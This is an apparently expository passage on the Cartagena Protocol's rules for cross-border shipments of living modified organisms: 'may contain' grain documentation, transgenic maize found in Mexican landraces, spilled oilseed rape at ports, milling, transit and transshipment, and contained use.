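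### Reading a "may contain" invoice

Suppose a country that exports maize grows twelve modified events, and the importing country has approved ten of them. The invoice states that the cargo may contain any of the twelve. The importing authority cannot tell from the invoice whether the two unapproved events make up a tenth of the grain or none of it.

If the importing country refused the ship, it would also have to refuse every later cargo with the same invoice until it had approved the last two events. *Intervention on Article 18*, an undated advocacy statement, makes this objection to "may contain", arguing that the wording puts pressure on an importing country to approve everything the exporting country has approved, even events that are not in the cargo. The pressure would be greatest on a country with few other suppliers.

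The authority could test the cargo instead. If the grain is well mixed and one kernel in a thousand carries an unapproved event, a random sample of 3,000 kernels has about a 95% chance of including at least one such kernel. If the share is one in ten thousand, the chance falls to about 26%. The country also needs a laboratory with a test for that event. The Curitiba decision encourages governments to develop cheap and reliable methods of sampling and detection, but it does not require the exporter to supply a test.

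Better information from the exporting country could shorten the list. The decision invites governments to post which events farmers grow commercially in each planting cycle, where they grow them, and the names and codes. If the two unapproved events grow only in the north of the country, a buyer can look for maize from the south, though handlers would still have to keep northern and southern maize apart on the way to the port. The decision also clarifies that a "may contain" list need not include other species, so the invoice for a maize cargo need not list modified soybeans, even if a few might remain in the hold from an earlier cargo.

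Exporters still have a reasonable case for "may contain", because separate silos and repeated tests cost money even if the importer has no objection to any of the varieties. The objection in *Intervention on Article 18* is strongest when an importer has refused an event or has not yet assessed it. The difference between the two phrases hardly matters to a country that has approved all twelve.

### The decision that Curitiba postponed

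In BS-III/10, the Parties agreed to review their experience at their fifth meeting, in 2010, with a view to considering a decision at the sixth that would require all documents to state that a shipment "contains" LMOs. They undertook only to consider such a decision, and set no date for ending the "may contain" option, although Third World Network took BS-III/10 to mean that the option should end after the interim period.

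The agenda in the Convention on Biological Diversity's report of the sixth meeting, in 2012, lists the paragraphs of Article 18 on organisms for contained use, organisms for release and possible standards, but not the paragraph on grain.

More recent meetings have dealt with the treaty's implementation in general. In August 2026 the Convention's implementation body adopted a recommendation on the review of the Protocol (Nyingi and Kantai, 2026, *Summary of the 28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body*). The Parties then met in Yerevan in October. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* mentions a decision on the risk assessment of LMOs, but not grain or its documents. It names only some of the roughly fifty agenda items, so this omission is weak evidence that the rules on cargo documents stayed the same.

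### Grain from countries outside the treaty

The United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Russia all export large amounts of grain, and none is a Party, so Article 11(1) does not oblige them to post a notice when they approve a new crop. BS-III/10 also expressly exempts movements between Parties and non-Parties from its detailed list of requirements. A cargo of American maize can therefore arrive in Kenya without the codes and names that the decision requires for a cargo from South Africa.

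Article 24 makes the Party responsible for keeping such trade consistent with the Protocol's objective, since a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it. The treaty does not specify how Kenya should do this when it imports American maize. Article 24 also obliges the Parties to encourage non-Parties to join and to contribute information to the Clearing-House. In BS-III/10, the Parties urge other governments to use the standard documents and invite them to report which events their farmers grow.

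An importing country's own law can require more than the treaty does, and it applies to exporters from non-Parties such as the United States as well as from Parties such as South Africa. The gap between Parties and non-Parties is therefore widest in countries that rely on the treaty alone. A declaration under Article 11(6) may not help these countries much either, because it applies to organisms that a Party has announced under Article 11(1). A crop approved in the United States would have no such notice unless a Party had approved it too.

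Article 24 lets Parties make separate agreements with non-Parties about this trade. Gret describes Mexico as torn at Curitiba between the Protocol and its arrangement with the United States and Canada. The preamble to BS-III/10 accepts that Parties may make such agreements on identifying modified grain. Mackenzie and colleagues note that it is unclear whether Article 14's ban on lowering the level of protection also covers agreements with non-Parties. If it does not, a large exporter outside the treaty could negotiate weaker documentation requirements with one importer at a time.

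Brazil, by contrast, is both a large exporter and a Party. Its traders compete with Argentine and American companies, for which the Curitiba list is not a treaty requirement. This may help explain why Brazil resisted detailed rules in 2005, but not why New Zealand also resisted them.

### How well governments keep to the procedure

Article 11 depends heavily on governments posting their decisions. An importing country cannot assess a crop it has not heard of, and a missing notice may weaken the country's declaration. Obvious checks would be how many decisions governments have posted under Article 11 and under AIA, how many countries have made declarations, and how many notices appeared after the fifteenth day.

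The Protocol's official review, the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol*, does not measure any of these directly. Its dozens of indicators include the percentage of Parties that make mandatory information available to the Clearing-House and the percentage with documentation requirements for commodity LMOs, both based on governments' answers in their national reports. The review also counts how many decisions on the Clearing-House had a risk assessment attached as of 31 December 2025, but this indicator does not separate grain from seed.

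None of the indicators tracks the fifteen-day deadline. The general measure of a Party's compliance with the Protocol combines data on whether it posts information, has measures in place and submits a national report. Only the last of these includes a deadline. A country could post every crop approval six months late and still do well on this measure if it submitted its national report on time.

Self-reporting may also hide missing notices, because a ministry that forgot to post an approval may not remember it when filling in a questionnaire. If a country publishes its approvals at home, an outside researcher could check fairly easily by comparing the national list with the Clearing-House and counting the days between the two dates. This would be much harder for countries that do not publish their approvals.

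At their tenth meeting, the Parties reminded each other of the duty to name a national focal point for the Clearing-House, according to a decision on compliance from the Convention on Biological Diversity. The reminder suggests that some governments had not named one. A country without a focal point may be slow to post its own approvals and may have nobody reading other countries' notices.

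## When imported grain is spilled or planted

A maize kernel is both a food and a seed. Its embryo survives drying, shipping and months in a silo, so the kernel can still grow unless somebody mills, cracks or heats it. Mexico imports 10 to 12 million tonnes of yellow maize a year, according to *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use* (Ayala-Angulo, González and colleagues, 2023). Most of it comes from the United States, where about 95% of the maize is genetically modified, and the Mexican government does not keep it apart from other grain.

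The exemption for grain depends on people using the grain as intended. But Ayala-Angulo and colleagues cite a national survey in which almost 3% of Mexican farmers had planted grain from Diconsa, a state agency that distributed subsidised food to villages. They add that this grain can germinate and shed pollen.

Whether 3% is a lot depends on whether one counts the grain, as a customs officer would, or the hectares planted with it, as a botanist would. If 50,000 farmers each sowed 25 kilograms of imported maize on 1.25 hectares, they would use 1,250 tonnes, or about 0.01% of a year's imports. The declared use would be correct for the other 99.99% of the grain, but modified maize would be growing on more than 60,000 hectares.

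### Whose intention counts

Suppose a South African exporter sells a cargo of modified maize to a Mexican mill. The mill resells a few tonnes to a village shop, where a farmer buys a sack and plants it. The exporter and the mill intended the maize as food, but the farmer intended to grow it. Article 7 exempts organisms "intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing" without specifying whose intention counts.

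The farmer's intention can hardly be the test, because AIA takes place before the shipment, when nobody knows which farmers will buy the grain. The exporter's intention is easier to establish because it appears on the invoice, but the exporter may know little about village shops in Mexico. The mill knows more, but it may not yet have decided to resell any grain when it signed the contract.

The case is harder when the exporter and the mill both know that farmers will plant some of the maize. In ordinary language, a person can foresee a result without intending it, and the negotiators had dropped the wording "destined for growth". The most natural reading is therefore that whether the shipment is lawful depends on the purpose of the sale at the time of shipment, and that a farmer's later decision to plant the grain does not make it an unlawful shipment of seed.

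On that reading, nobody has to ask for consent under the treaty before the farmer plants the maize. The exporter states on the cargo documents that the grain is not for planting, but no provision requires it to confirm what happened to the grain afterwards, obtain a promise from the buyer or report a resale. In the text published by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2020), Article 2(2) gives Parties, including the importing state, a general duty to ensure that people handle, use and release LMOs in a way that "prevents or reduces the risks to biological diversity". Mexico would have to meet that duty through its own laws on seed and planting.

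### The first tests in Oaxaca

People first domesticated maize in Mexico. Farmers there still grow about 60 traditional varieties, or landraces, and wild relatives that can cross with maize grow there too. Most small farmers save seed from their own harvest or get it from other farmers, so a new gene can pass from field to field without anyone buying seed. In 1998 the government stopped allowing field tests and commercial planting of modified maize, to keep its genes out of the landraces and wild relatives.

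In the autumn of 2000, two biologists from the University of California, Berkeley, collected maize cobs from four fields in the mountains of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. *Transgenic DNA Introgressed into Traditional Maize Landraces in Oaxaca, Mexico* (Quist and Chapela, 2001) reports that they tested six of the cobs for the 35S promoter, a short piece of virus DNA that switches on the added gene in most modified maize. Four cobs tested weakly positive. Grain from a Diconsa store tested strongly positive, much like known modified maize, while maize from Peru and kernels collected in Oaxaca in 1971 tested negative. The weak signals suggested that only some of the kernels on each cob carried the promoter, which is what pollen from a nearby modified plant would produce.

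Quist and Chapela also tried to find out where in the maize genome the promoter was. They used inverse PCR, which copies the unknown DNA on either side of a known sequence. They concluded that the promoter was in many places and that the modified DNA probably passed from one generation to the next. Kaplinsky, Braun and Lisch argued in *Maize transgene results in Mexico are artefacts* that the variety of locations seemed to be an artefact of the method.

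In April 2002 the journal *Nature*, which had published the paper, concluded in an editorial note that the evidence was "not sufficient to justify the publication of the original paper". It printed the criticisms with the authors' reply and new data so that readers could judge. The dispute was mainly about where in the genome the DNA had been inserted and whether it had become a stable part of the landraces. Most critics did not deny that the cobs could contain modified DNA. Mexican government agencies also reported finding it in Oaxaca, but did not publish their studies in peer-reviewed journals.

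### Two surveys of the same villages

The next large survey, *Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca, Mexico* (Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues, 2005), detected no transgenes in 153,746 kernels. The researchers collected cobs from 870 plants in 125 fields at the end of 2003 and 2004. Two commercial laboratories tested the kernels for the 35S promoter and a second sequence common in modified maize. In 2004 the researchers included weak-looking plants because they expected crosses with American varieties to grow poorly in the mountains.

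The survey's upper limit on modified maize in 2004 depends on how you count the sample. If every kernel is an independent observation, the survey shows with 95% confidence that no more than about 3 kernels in 100,000 were modified. But kernels on one cob share a mother and often a father, so they are not independent. If each cob counts only once, as many as 4 cobs in 1,000 could have held at least one modified kernel. Ortiz-García and colleagues thought the true limit was probably about 1 kernel in 10,000, and they warned against applying the result to other regions or earlier years. In a reply to critics, Ortiz-García and colleagues (2005) complained that scientists, officials and journalists had oversimplified the result.

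Four years later, *Transgenes in Mexican maize* (Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, 2009) reported three rounds of sampling. In maize collected at 23 places in 2001, two laboratories confirmed the 35S promoter in 21 of 1,867 seedlings, all from three of the places. Samples from nine places in 2002 were negative. In 2004 the team returned to two of the villages where it had found the promoter, took 300 leaves from each of 30 fields per village, and found the promoter in 11 of the 60 fields.

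Ortiz-García and colleagues had sampled the same two villages that year:

| Village | Ortiz-García and colleagues, 2004 | Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Santa María Jaltianguis | 5 fields, 6,400 kernels, all negative | 30 fields, 8 positive |
| Santiago Xiacui | 5 fields, 5,620 kernels, all negative | 30 fields, 3 positive |

Differences in sampling could help explain these results. If 8 of every 30 fields in one village and 3 of every 30 in the other contained modified maize, a team that picked five fields at random in each village would miss all of the affected fields about one time in eight. Even in an affected field, it could easily miss the modified plants. The leaves from each field were tested in six groups of fifty, and in nine of the eleven positive fields only one group was positive. A field like that might have one modified plant in 300, whereas Ortiz-García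 and colleagues usually took about ten cobs per field. They could still have detected the plant's pollen in cobs from other plants, but not reliably.

Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues made a similar argument using a computer model of 1,000 villages. When modified plants grow in clusters, testing thousands of kernels from a few fields reveals less than the number of kernels suggests. But clustering alone does not explain why the 2004 survey found no modified maize. In the model, if the promoter made up 2 in 10,000 gene copies on average, the survey still had a better than 90% chance of detecting it, assuming that plants pollinate each other normally. Modified maize was therefore probably rarer than that across the region, even if it was present in a few villages.

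Laboratory error is another possible explanation. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues sent one of the commercial laboratories three leaf samples that they knew to be modified, and it reported two as negative. But it correctly identified modified kernels mixed into ordinary ones, even at one in a thousand. Ortiz-García and colleagues had sent kernels, so this test casts little doubt on their result. The positive results from 2004 are weaker than those from 2001, because they rest on two repeated tests in a single laboratory, while two laboratories confirmed the earlier results.

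### From presence to harm

Later surveys leave little doubt that modified maize has grown in Mexican fields. Rendón-Aguilar, Bernal-Ramírez and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal dynamics of detected transgenes in maize landraces*, tested 1,412 samples they collected in Oaxaca between 2008 and 2018 and found modified DNA in 24 (1.7%), mostly in amounts too small to measure. Ayala-Angulo and colleagues, who did fieldwork in 2017 and 2018, report positive results for 2% of samples from Mexico City, 7% from Oaxaca and 13% from Chiapas, on the border with Guatemala. The percentages from different surveys can't be read as a trend, because the researchers sampled different places and used different tests. Agapito-Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues (2017), in *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited*, blame the mix of positive and negative findings on the lack of common methods.

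It is less certain that the modified genes persist. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues thought it unlikely that more modified genes had arrived between 2001 and 2004, because none of the farmers they sampled reported using seed from outside the area. Rendón-Aguilar and colleagues found modified maize in two municipalities in 2008 but not in 2010, while others that tested negative in 2008 tested positive in 2011. They attribute the changes mainly to seed from elsewhere. Both accounts could be true, in different villages. The difference matters to a government that wants landraces free of modified genes, because a ban on new seed would be enough if the genes die out on their own, but not if they persist.

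The route is also uncertain. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation (CEC), which Canada, Mexico and the United States set up alongside their trade agreement, published *Maize and Biodiversity* (2004), a report on modified maize in Mexico. A version leaked before publication, and Lim and Chee (2004) circulated an unofficial translation in *Report on Effects of Transgenic Maize in Mexico*. According to the translation, the modified genes probably came mainly from American grain, and farmers planting Diconsa grain were a probable route. It also mentions migrant workers who bring seed home.

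Ayala-Angulo and colleagues add other possibilities, including hybrid seed from government programmes and seed smuggled in from Central America. They did not ask farmers in their questionnaire whether they had planted Diconsa grain. More than a fifth of their samples from Chiapas came from hybrid or other improved varieties, so the high figure there may be due more to the seed trade than to food imports. It is well established that some farmers plant grain sold as food, and this is probably how most of the modified genes reached the landraces, though that has not been proven.

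The evidence of harm is much weaker. The leaked text reports no evidence that the modified traits then in use had significantly damaged health or the environment in Mexico or the United States, but adds that nobody had studied the question in Mexican ecosystems. According to EcoAméricas' *New CEC report stokes Mexican biosafety debate* (2004), the published report also stressed that it had found no evidence of such risk from the modified maize detected in Mexican fields. Finding no evidence of damage gives little reassurance unless a study has looked for it.

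According to the leaked text, there is no reason why a modified gene should reduce the diversity of landraces more than any other gene from a modern variety. Maize has tens of thousands of genes, and adding one does not displace the rest. Whether the gene spreads depends on the trait it confers. A gene that protects the plant from local insects could spread because plants that carry it produce more seed, whereas tolerance of a weedkiller gives no advantage in a field that nobody sprays. A gene that has spread widely might be impossible to remove.

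Many farmers in Oaxaca object to any modified gene in their maize, whatever its biological effect. According to the leaked text, they regard it as contamination and a threat to their culture. Their objection does not depend on further ecological research, but it is unclear where it fits in the Protocol, because Article 26 gives social and economic effects only a limited role.

Mexican law has become stricter on planting. A constitutional amendment of March 2025 requires maize grown in Mexico to be free of genetic modification by techniques that overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, wording close to the Protocol's definition of modern biotechnology. The amendment does not ban imports of modified grain, but uses of such maize other than planting need an assessment. In December 2024, a panel under the trade agreement with the United States and Canada had ruled against Mexico's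 restrictions on modified maize as food. Mexico now prohibits growing modified maize but imports millions of tonnes of kernels that could grow if planted, and it relies on farmers and inspectors to keep them out of the fields.

### Oilseed rape at ports and railways

Oilseed rape is a better test case for spillage than maize, which rarely survives without cultivation. Rape seeds are tiny, fall easily from lorries and wagons, and grow on gravel and roadside verges.

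Japan imports modified rapeseed to press for oil, mostly from Canada, and does not grow it commercially. In 2004 researchers from Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies found rapeseed modified to tolerate herbicide growing wild at most of the ports they examined and along some roads. They did not find the modified genes in the seed of two related species nearby. Later they found rapeseed plants that tolerated two different herbicides, a combination no company sold, which suggests spilled modified plants had crossed with each other. They also reported seeds from a probable cross with a wild relative, *Brassica rapa*, on a riverbank.

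Japan's agriculture ministry has surveyed the land around ports since 2006. Its results up to the early 2020s showed modified rapeseed still growing near where ships unload, but no sign that it was spreading further. Because ships keep arriving, it is hard to tell from these surveys whether the plants sustain their own population or new spills replenish it every year. Researchers could find out by tracking the plants at a port where imports had stopped.

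Botanists found genetically modified oilseed rape beside Swiss railway tracks and at the Rhine port of Basel in 2011 and 2012, although Switzerland had not approved it for growing or import. It probably came from a small amount of rapeseed mixed into wheat from Canada. A wheat importer does not declare how rapeseed will be used, because it does not mean to buy any. Many of the plants tolerated glyphosate, the weedkiller that railway companies sprayed on their tracks, so the spraying removed their competitors.

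The oilseed rape surveys support the developing countries' claim in the negotiations that living grain would spill and grow. They also show some crossing, mostly among rape plants. But neither country's surveys demonstrated damage to wild plant populations, and glyphosate tolerance is little help to a plant in an unsprayed meadow. An exporter could fairly argue that some seed escapes with little effect, as the exemption's supporters expected. That argument is weaker for traits that would help a plant in the wild, such as resistance to insects or drought.

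### Milling

An importing country can have the grain milled so that it cannot grow, whatever the buyer intends. According to BioCentury's *NAFTA group backs Mexican GMO freeze* (2004), the CEC advised Mexico to keep its planting restrictions and reduce imports of live modified maize, for example by accepting only milled maize from the United States.

The US government objected that milling at the border would significantly raise the price of American maize for Mexican livestock farmers and consumers, and it also cited higher shipping costs and problems with quality. *U.S. Calls NAFTA Environmental Report “Flawed, Unscientific”* (2004), the joint statement from the Office of the US Trade Representative and other agencies that made these claims, gives no figures, and the United States had an obvious interest as the exporter. But the agencies also pointed out that the CEC had made no economic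 analysis of its recommendations, so neither side had shown whether milling was worth its cost.

The American agencies also said that asking for milling contradicted the report's finding that modified genes were no worse for maize diversity than other modern genes. This is less of a contradiction than they claimed, because a government may want to prevent something it could not undo later, even if it has no evidence of harm so far. Their better point was that milling would not preserve the diversity of Mexican maize, which, according to the leaked text, is under pressure mainly from economic change in the countryside.

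Several governments in southern Africa had already faced the same choice in 2002, after harvests failed. The United States sent whole maize through the United Nations World Food Programme, and some of it was genetically modified. Officials feared that hungry families would save some of the kernels for planting. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique asked for the maize to be milled before distribution. Lesotho and Swaziland accepted whole grain, with warnings not to plant it. Zambia refused modified maize even when milled, because its government also doubted that it was safe to eat.

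Milling eased fears in the countries that required it that the maize would be planted, but it could not resolve Zambia's doubts about health. It also slowed relief, because aid agencies had to find mills with spare capacity and move the maize through them. Maize meal also spoils sooner than whole kernels. In Zambia, the agency had to remove modified maize already in the country and look for other supplies. A country that buys grain for feed in a normal year can plan for milling and pass on the cost, but a delay of a few weeks matters far more during a famine.

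The Protocol, which was not yet in force in 2002, does not require milling, though a Party can now demand it under its own law if its trade obligations allow. Milling grain before export keeps living kernels out of the importing country. If the grain is instead milled far inland after it arrives, kernels can spill along several hundred kilometres of road or railway on the way to the mill.

### What Article 17 covers

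Article 17, on unintentional movements across borders, would apply to spilled grain only if the spill might carry an LMO into another state and was likely to do significant harm to biological diversity there. Under the text from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a Party that knows of such a release under its jurisdiction must notify the states that may be affected, the Biosafety Clearing-House and, where appropriate, international organisations. The notice should give the estimated quantity, the organism's traits, the circumstances and date of the release, the possible harm and ways to manage it. The Party must also consult the affected states immediately so that they can decide on a response.

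Oilseed rape that spills from a wagon and grows beside a Japanese port does not meet these conditions, because the seed crossed the border intentionally, as cargo, and the plants are unlikely to cross another. The same is true of maize that a farmer plants in central Oaxaca. But if the farmer plants it in Chiapas, a few kilometres from Guatemala, pollen or seed could cross the border, and Mexico might have to notify Guatemala. The duty would fall on Mexico, where the release took place, not on the country that exported the grain.

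Even then, Mexico would have to notify only if significant adverse effects were likely. There is little evidence of harm from modified maize, so a government could reasonably conclude that such effects are unlikely. The duty also depends on what the government knows, so a state that never tests its fields will rarely have anything to report. At their seventh meeting, in 2014, the Parties invited governments to submit information on actual cases, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)*.

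Article 17 requires a state to report and consult after a release, but not to prevent one. EU law goes further. Article 14 of Regulation 1946/2003 requires member states to take appropriate measures to prevent unintentional transboundary movements of GMOs, whether or not they expect significant harm. A port authority could meet such a duty by covering wagons and regularly weeding around unloading sites, which would cost much less than milling the whole cargo.

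## Transit: what a state on the route may still demand

Grain can also spill in a country it is only passing through. Suppose a South African company wants to send modified maize seed by lorry to landlocked Malawi, and the lorry has to cross Mozambique. All three countries are Parties to the Protocol. Farmers in Malawi will plant the seed, so the company needs Malawi's advance informed agreement before the first shipment. But the Protocol does not require the company to notify Mozambique, because Article 6(1) exempts organisms in transit from the advance informed agreement procedure.

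Mackenzie and colleagues explain that the exemption applies only between the exporting Party and the transit Party. Malawi's position is the same as if the seed had arrived directly. If the lorry carried grain for milling instead, Malawi would deal with it under Article 11, and Mozambique would still have no right to notice under the treaty.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 6. Transit and Contained Use* makes the exemption "without prejudice to any right of a Party of transit to regulate the transport" of LMOs through its territory. These words preserve a power that every state, including those outside the treaty, already has over its own territory under general international law. Mozambique can pass a law that requires advance notice, a risk assessment or written consent before the lorry enters. Without such a law, the company can drive through without asking.

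Article 6(1) also treats posting transit decisions about a specific LMO on the Biosafety Clearing-House as a Party's right, although Mackenzie and colleagues say that a Party should post them.

### The papers that travel with the cargo

The rest of the Protocol still applies to cargo in transit, including the rules in Article 18 on handling, packaging and documents. The documents for a load of seed must identify the organism, give any requirements for safe handling and transport, and name the exporter and importer. An official in Mozambique who asks for them can find out what a lorry is carrying and whom to call if it overturns.

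It is less clear who must make sure that the papers exist. The Parties asked for views on this, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Obligations and Rights of Transit States* (2006) reproduces the eight replies, from the EU, New Zealand, Norway, Argentina, Canada, the United States and two trade associations. No small island developing state and no government in Africa or Asia replied.

Five of the eight replies put the responsibility on the exporting Party alone, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Other Scientific and Technical Issues That May Be Necessary for the Effective* (2006). New Zealand argued that only the exporting country can provide and verify the information. This makes sense when the exporting country is a Party, but Argentina pointed to cargoes that cross a Party between two non-Parties, such as Argentine soybeans bound for Russia. Neither Argentina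 nor Russia has a treaty duty to provide documents, and Argentina did not want the transit state to have one either.

The International Grain Trade Coalition, which represents importers and exporters, went further and asked the Parties to confirm that the documentation rules for grain do not apply in transit. But Canada, itself a large exporter, thought that every article except those on advance informed agreement (AIA) appeared to apply to transit.

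The Parties did not settle the matter. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Other issues (Transit)*, their decision of March 2006, they asked for more views, including on whether a transit Party takes on an exporter's obligations. By 2010 they had received none. They postponed the subject to their eighth meeting and encouraged governments to keep using domestic law, according to *Rights and/or obligations of Parties of transit of living modified organisms*. *Transit and contained use of living modified organisms (Article 6)* records that at that meeting, in 2016, they encouraged each other to post their transit laws. A background note for the next meeting, *Transit and Contained Use of Living Modified Organisms* (2018), deals only with contained use, despite its title.

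### The Basel Convention and the clause on navigation

The Basel Convention of 1989, which governs trade in hazardous waste, gives transit states more power than the Protocol does. Its consent procedure, the counterpart of AIA, applies to them as well as to the importing state. The Protocol's negotiators considered the same arrangement but did not adopt it.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of cargo differently. If every state on the route could refuse modified seed, Mozambique could override Malawi's decision to accept it. The risk in transit also differs, because solvent does damage wherever it leaks, while a spilled kernel has to germinate and survive before it can affect anything. But an established plant can reproduce, so a transit state could have more trouble removing it than cleaning up solvent.

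The negotiators did copy one Basel clause word for word. Article 2(3) of the Protocol does not affect states' sovereignty over their territorial sea, their rights in the waters beyond it, or the navigational rights of ships and aircraft. In the Basel Convention, this clause addresses the possibility that a coastal state might try to use its power over waste in transit against a ship that is only sailing past.

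The Protocol gives transit states no such power, so the clause limits much less. It confirms that a coastal state's own transit law must respect the law of the sea, which would be true without the clause. Negotiators disagreed about whether the Protocol needed it. In 2003, Mackenzie and colleagues knew of no concrete case of conflict even under the Basel Convention.

### A ship passing through territorial waters

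Suppose a ship carrying modified maize seed from South Africa to Kenya passes ten nautical miles off Mozambique without stopping. It is in Mozambique's territorial sea, which extends twelve nautical miles from the coast and is part of the country's territory. Fifty miles out, the ship would be in Mozambique's exclusive economic zone, where the country can take measures to protect the environment. That zone is not part of its territory, so Article 6(1), which refers to transport "through its territory", would not obviously cover the ship there.

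The seed could escape only in an accident, and maize that falls into the sea is very unlikely to grow. Live modified fish would be a more worrying cargo, because a wreck could release them into water where they can survive.

Mozambique can adopt rules to protect its marine environment, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross its territorial sea as long as they don't harm the country. Mackenzie and colleagues say these rights could conflict, and suggest that the duty under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea to protect the marine environment may take precedence. This argument seems strong enough to support rules on how a ship must secure its cargo. It is weaker as a basis for requiring consent, because a right of passage means little if the coastal state can withhold permission.

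Under the Protocol, Mozambique gets no notice of the shipment. The papers are on board, but no Mozambican official will see them unless the ship docks or gets into trouble.

### Grain moved between ships

Spills are much more likely if the cargo leaves the ship. Suppose a ship brings 30,000 tonnes of modified maize to a port on a small island, where cranes move it into smaller ships bound for neighbouring countries. If 0.01% falls onto the quay, the spill is three tonnes, or about ten million kernels.

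The Global Industry Coalition, which represents biotechnology companies, argued in its 2005 reply that packaging prevents any loss of material during transport. That may be true of seed in sealed bags, but loose grain spills, as the rapeseed growing around Japanese ports shows.

Transshipment means moving cargo from one ship to another on the way to its destination. Small island states raised it in the negotiations, and delegates discussed special rules on notice, consent or documents. None of these rules reached the final text, so transshipment appears to come under Article 6(1) like any other transit.

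Whether a shipment counts as transit depends on the definition, which the Protocol does not provide. New Zealand wanted to rely on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which goods are in transit if their journey begins and ends outside the country. Canada proposed wording based on a World Customs Organization definition, which expressly includes goods that are stored, divided or moved to another ship along the way. But Canada also offered a much narrower definition from its own plant health officials, under which a consignment must stay enclosed and may not be split, repackaged or combined with another.

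Hong Kong's *Genetically Modified Organisms (Control of Release) Ordinance* (2010) sets its own definitions. Cargo is in transit if it stays on board, and in "transhipment" if it leaves the vessel only to continue its journey. The table applies these definitions to loose grain.

| What happens in port | Customs definition | Canadian plant health definition | Hong Kong ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
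| The grain stays on the ship | Transit | Transit | Transit |
| Cranes move it to another ship | Transit | Probably not transit, because the grain does not stay enclosed | Transhipment |
| Handlers divide it between two ships | Transit | Not transit | Transhipment |
| Handlers mix it with other grain | Unclear | Not transit | Unclear |

The choice of definition has a limited effect on consent. Even if the island treated the maize as an import, the maize would come under Article 11 rather than AIA, and could still enter unless the island had a suitable law or declaration.

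The definition could matter more for documents. An island that imports grain and then ships it on might become a Party of export, which would have to make sure the documents are in order. Canada argued that the island should become one only if it had imported the organisms and "materially transformed" them before export. An island with few biosafety officials would have good reason to agree.

The island's government has much more control over a ship in its port than over one sailing past. It can require notice and covered conveyors, inspect the quay for seedlings, or turn the ship away. If it has no transit law, its only notice under the Protocol is the cargo papers, which may list every modified variety the maize might contain.

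Strict rules could also drive business away from the island. The grain traders' coalition warned that exporters would choose transit states with the least burdensome regulations, and the biotechnology companies made a similar point about ports. Both had an interest in light regulation, but the warning is plausible where several nearby ports compete for the same ships. Requiring covered conveyors would probably deter fewer customers than requiring a risk assessment that takes months.

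### Grain crossing a country by lorry

Now suppose the lorry from South Africa to Malawi carries whole maize for milling instead of seed for planting. It spends many hours on Mozambican roads, where kernels can fall from a badly closed tailgate or spill in a crash. The driver might sell a few sacks there, and the buyer might plant the kernels. A passing ship poses neither risk to farmers on shore.

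Mozambique has authority over the whole road. The right of innocent passage does not apply on land, and Article 2(3) protects the navigational rights of ships and aircraft, not lorries. But the GATT article that defines transit also guarantees freedom of transit for goods. New Zealand noted that, under another World Trade Organization agreement, countries must limit inspections and requests for information to what is "reasonable and necessary".

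A rule that lorries must be covered and sealed should be fairly easy to defend on those terms. New Zealand also pointed to an international customs convention that already has procedures for sealing and identifying goods in transit. Customs officers use seals to stop goods from being sold locally, and a seal would make it equally hard for a driver to sell maize to a farmer. A complete ban would be harder to justify, especially if Malawi had no other practical route.

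The driver has to stop at the border, so Mozambican officials can read the papers before the maize enters. But they may not learn of the cargo until the lorry arrives. If Mozambique wants time to assess the risk, it needs a law that requires advance notice.

### National transit laws

Hong Kong lets modified organisms pass through without approval but requires escapes to be reported. Section 7 of its ordinance exempts cargo in transit or transhipment from the ban on importing unapproved organisms for release. Section 5 makes it an offence to knowingly release an unapproved organism, punishable by up to a year in prison. Under section 6, anyone who controls an unapproved organism and knows that it has escaped must report the escape in writing as soon as practicable. The authorities can then dispose of the organism or order that person to do so.

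Hong Kong's Agriculture, Fisheries and Conservation Department (AFCD) describes the exemption more broadly, saying in its summary that the restrictions on release do not apply to cargo in transit or transhipment either. The ordinance is the better guide, and its sections 5 and 6 contain no such exception. The ordinance's approach suits a busy port because ships do not have to wait, but it depends on somebody noticing a spill and knowing that the grain is modified.

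EU law requires exporters to ensure that a transit Party receives notice if that Party has decided to regulate transit and has informed the Clearing-House (Regulation 1946/2003, Article 13, quoted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information Contained in the Third National Reports*, 2016). A country can therefore obtain notice of shipments from the EU by posting its decision. The rule does not cover grain from Brazil or the United States, so the country has to enforce its own law on those shipments.

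Many governments seem to have missed this opportunity. In the 2016 analysis, 84 of the 124 Parties that submitted reports said they regulated transit at least to some extent, but only 51 Parties had posted a law on the Clearing-House and marked it as relevant to transit or contained use. Fewer than half of the small island Parties had reported, and 54% of those that had did not regulate transit at all.

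The strictest law in the analysis prohibits all transit of LMOs. It is the Biosafety Act of a country in Asia and the Pacific that the Secretariat does not name. The analysis does not mention any transit state turning back a cargo, but the questionnaire covered only whether governments regulated transit, not whether they had refused a shipment. The form for the fifth national reports, on the Biosafety Clearing-House, has the same question about transit and none about refusals. Traders who know of a ban will probably choose another route, so even a strict law might rarely lead to a refusal.

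## Contained use: when a barrier replaces consent

Unlike cargo in transit, an organism for contained use stays in the country, perhaps for years. Walls, filters and locked doors are supposed to keep it out of the environment, so Article 6(2) exempts it from AIA. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Transit and Contained Use*, the exemption applies only if the contained use is "undertaken in accordance with the standards of the Party of import".

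### The three conditions

Mackenzie and colleagues read Article 6(2) as exempting a living modified organism from advance informed agreement only if it meets three conditions. The organism must be moving from one Party to another, it must be destined for contained use, and that use must meet the importing country's standards.

Suppose a South African university sends a modified soil bacterium to a laboratory in Kenya. If the Kenyan scientists plan to spray it on a field, the use is not contained, and the university needs Kenya's agreement first. Now suppose they will keep it indoors, but Kenya's standards require an autoclave (a steam steriliser for waste) and their laboratory doesn't have one. The use is contained but does not meet the standards.

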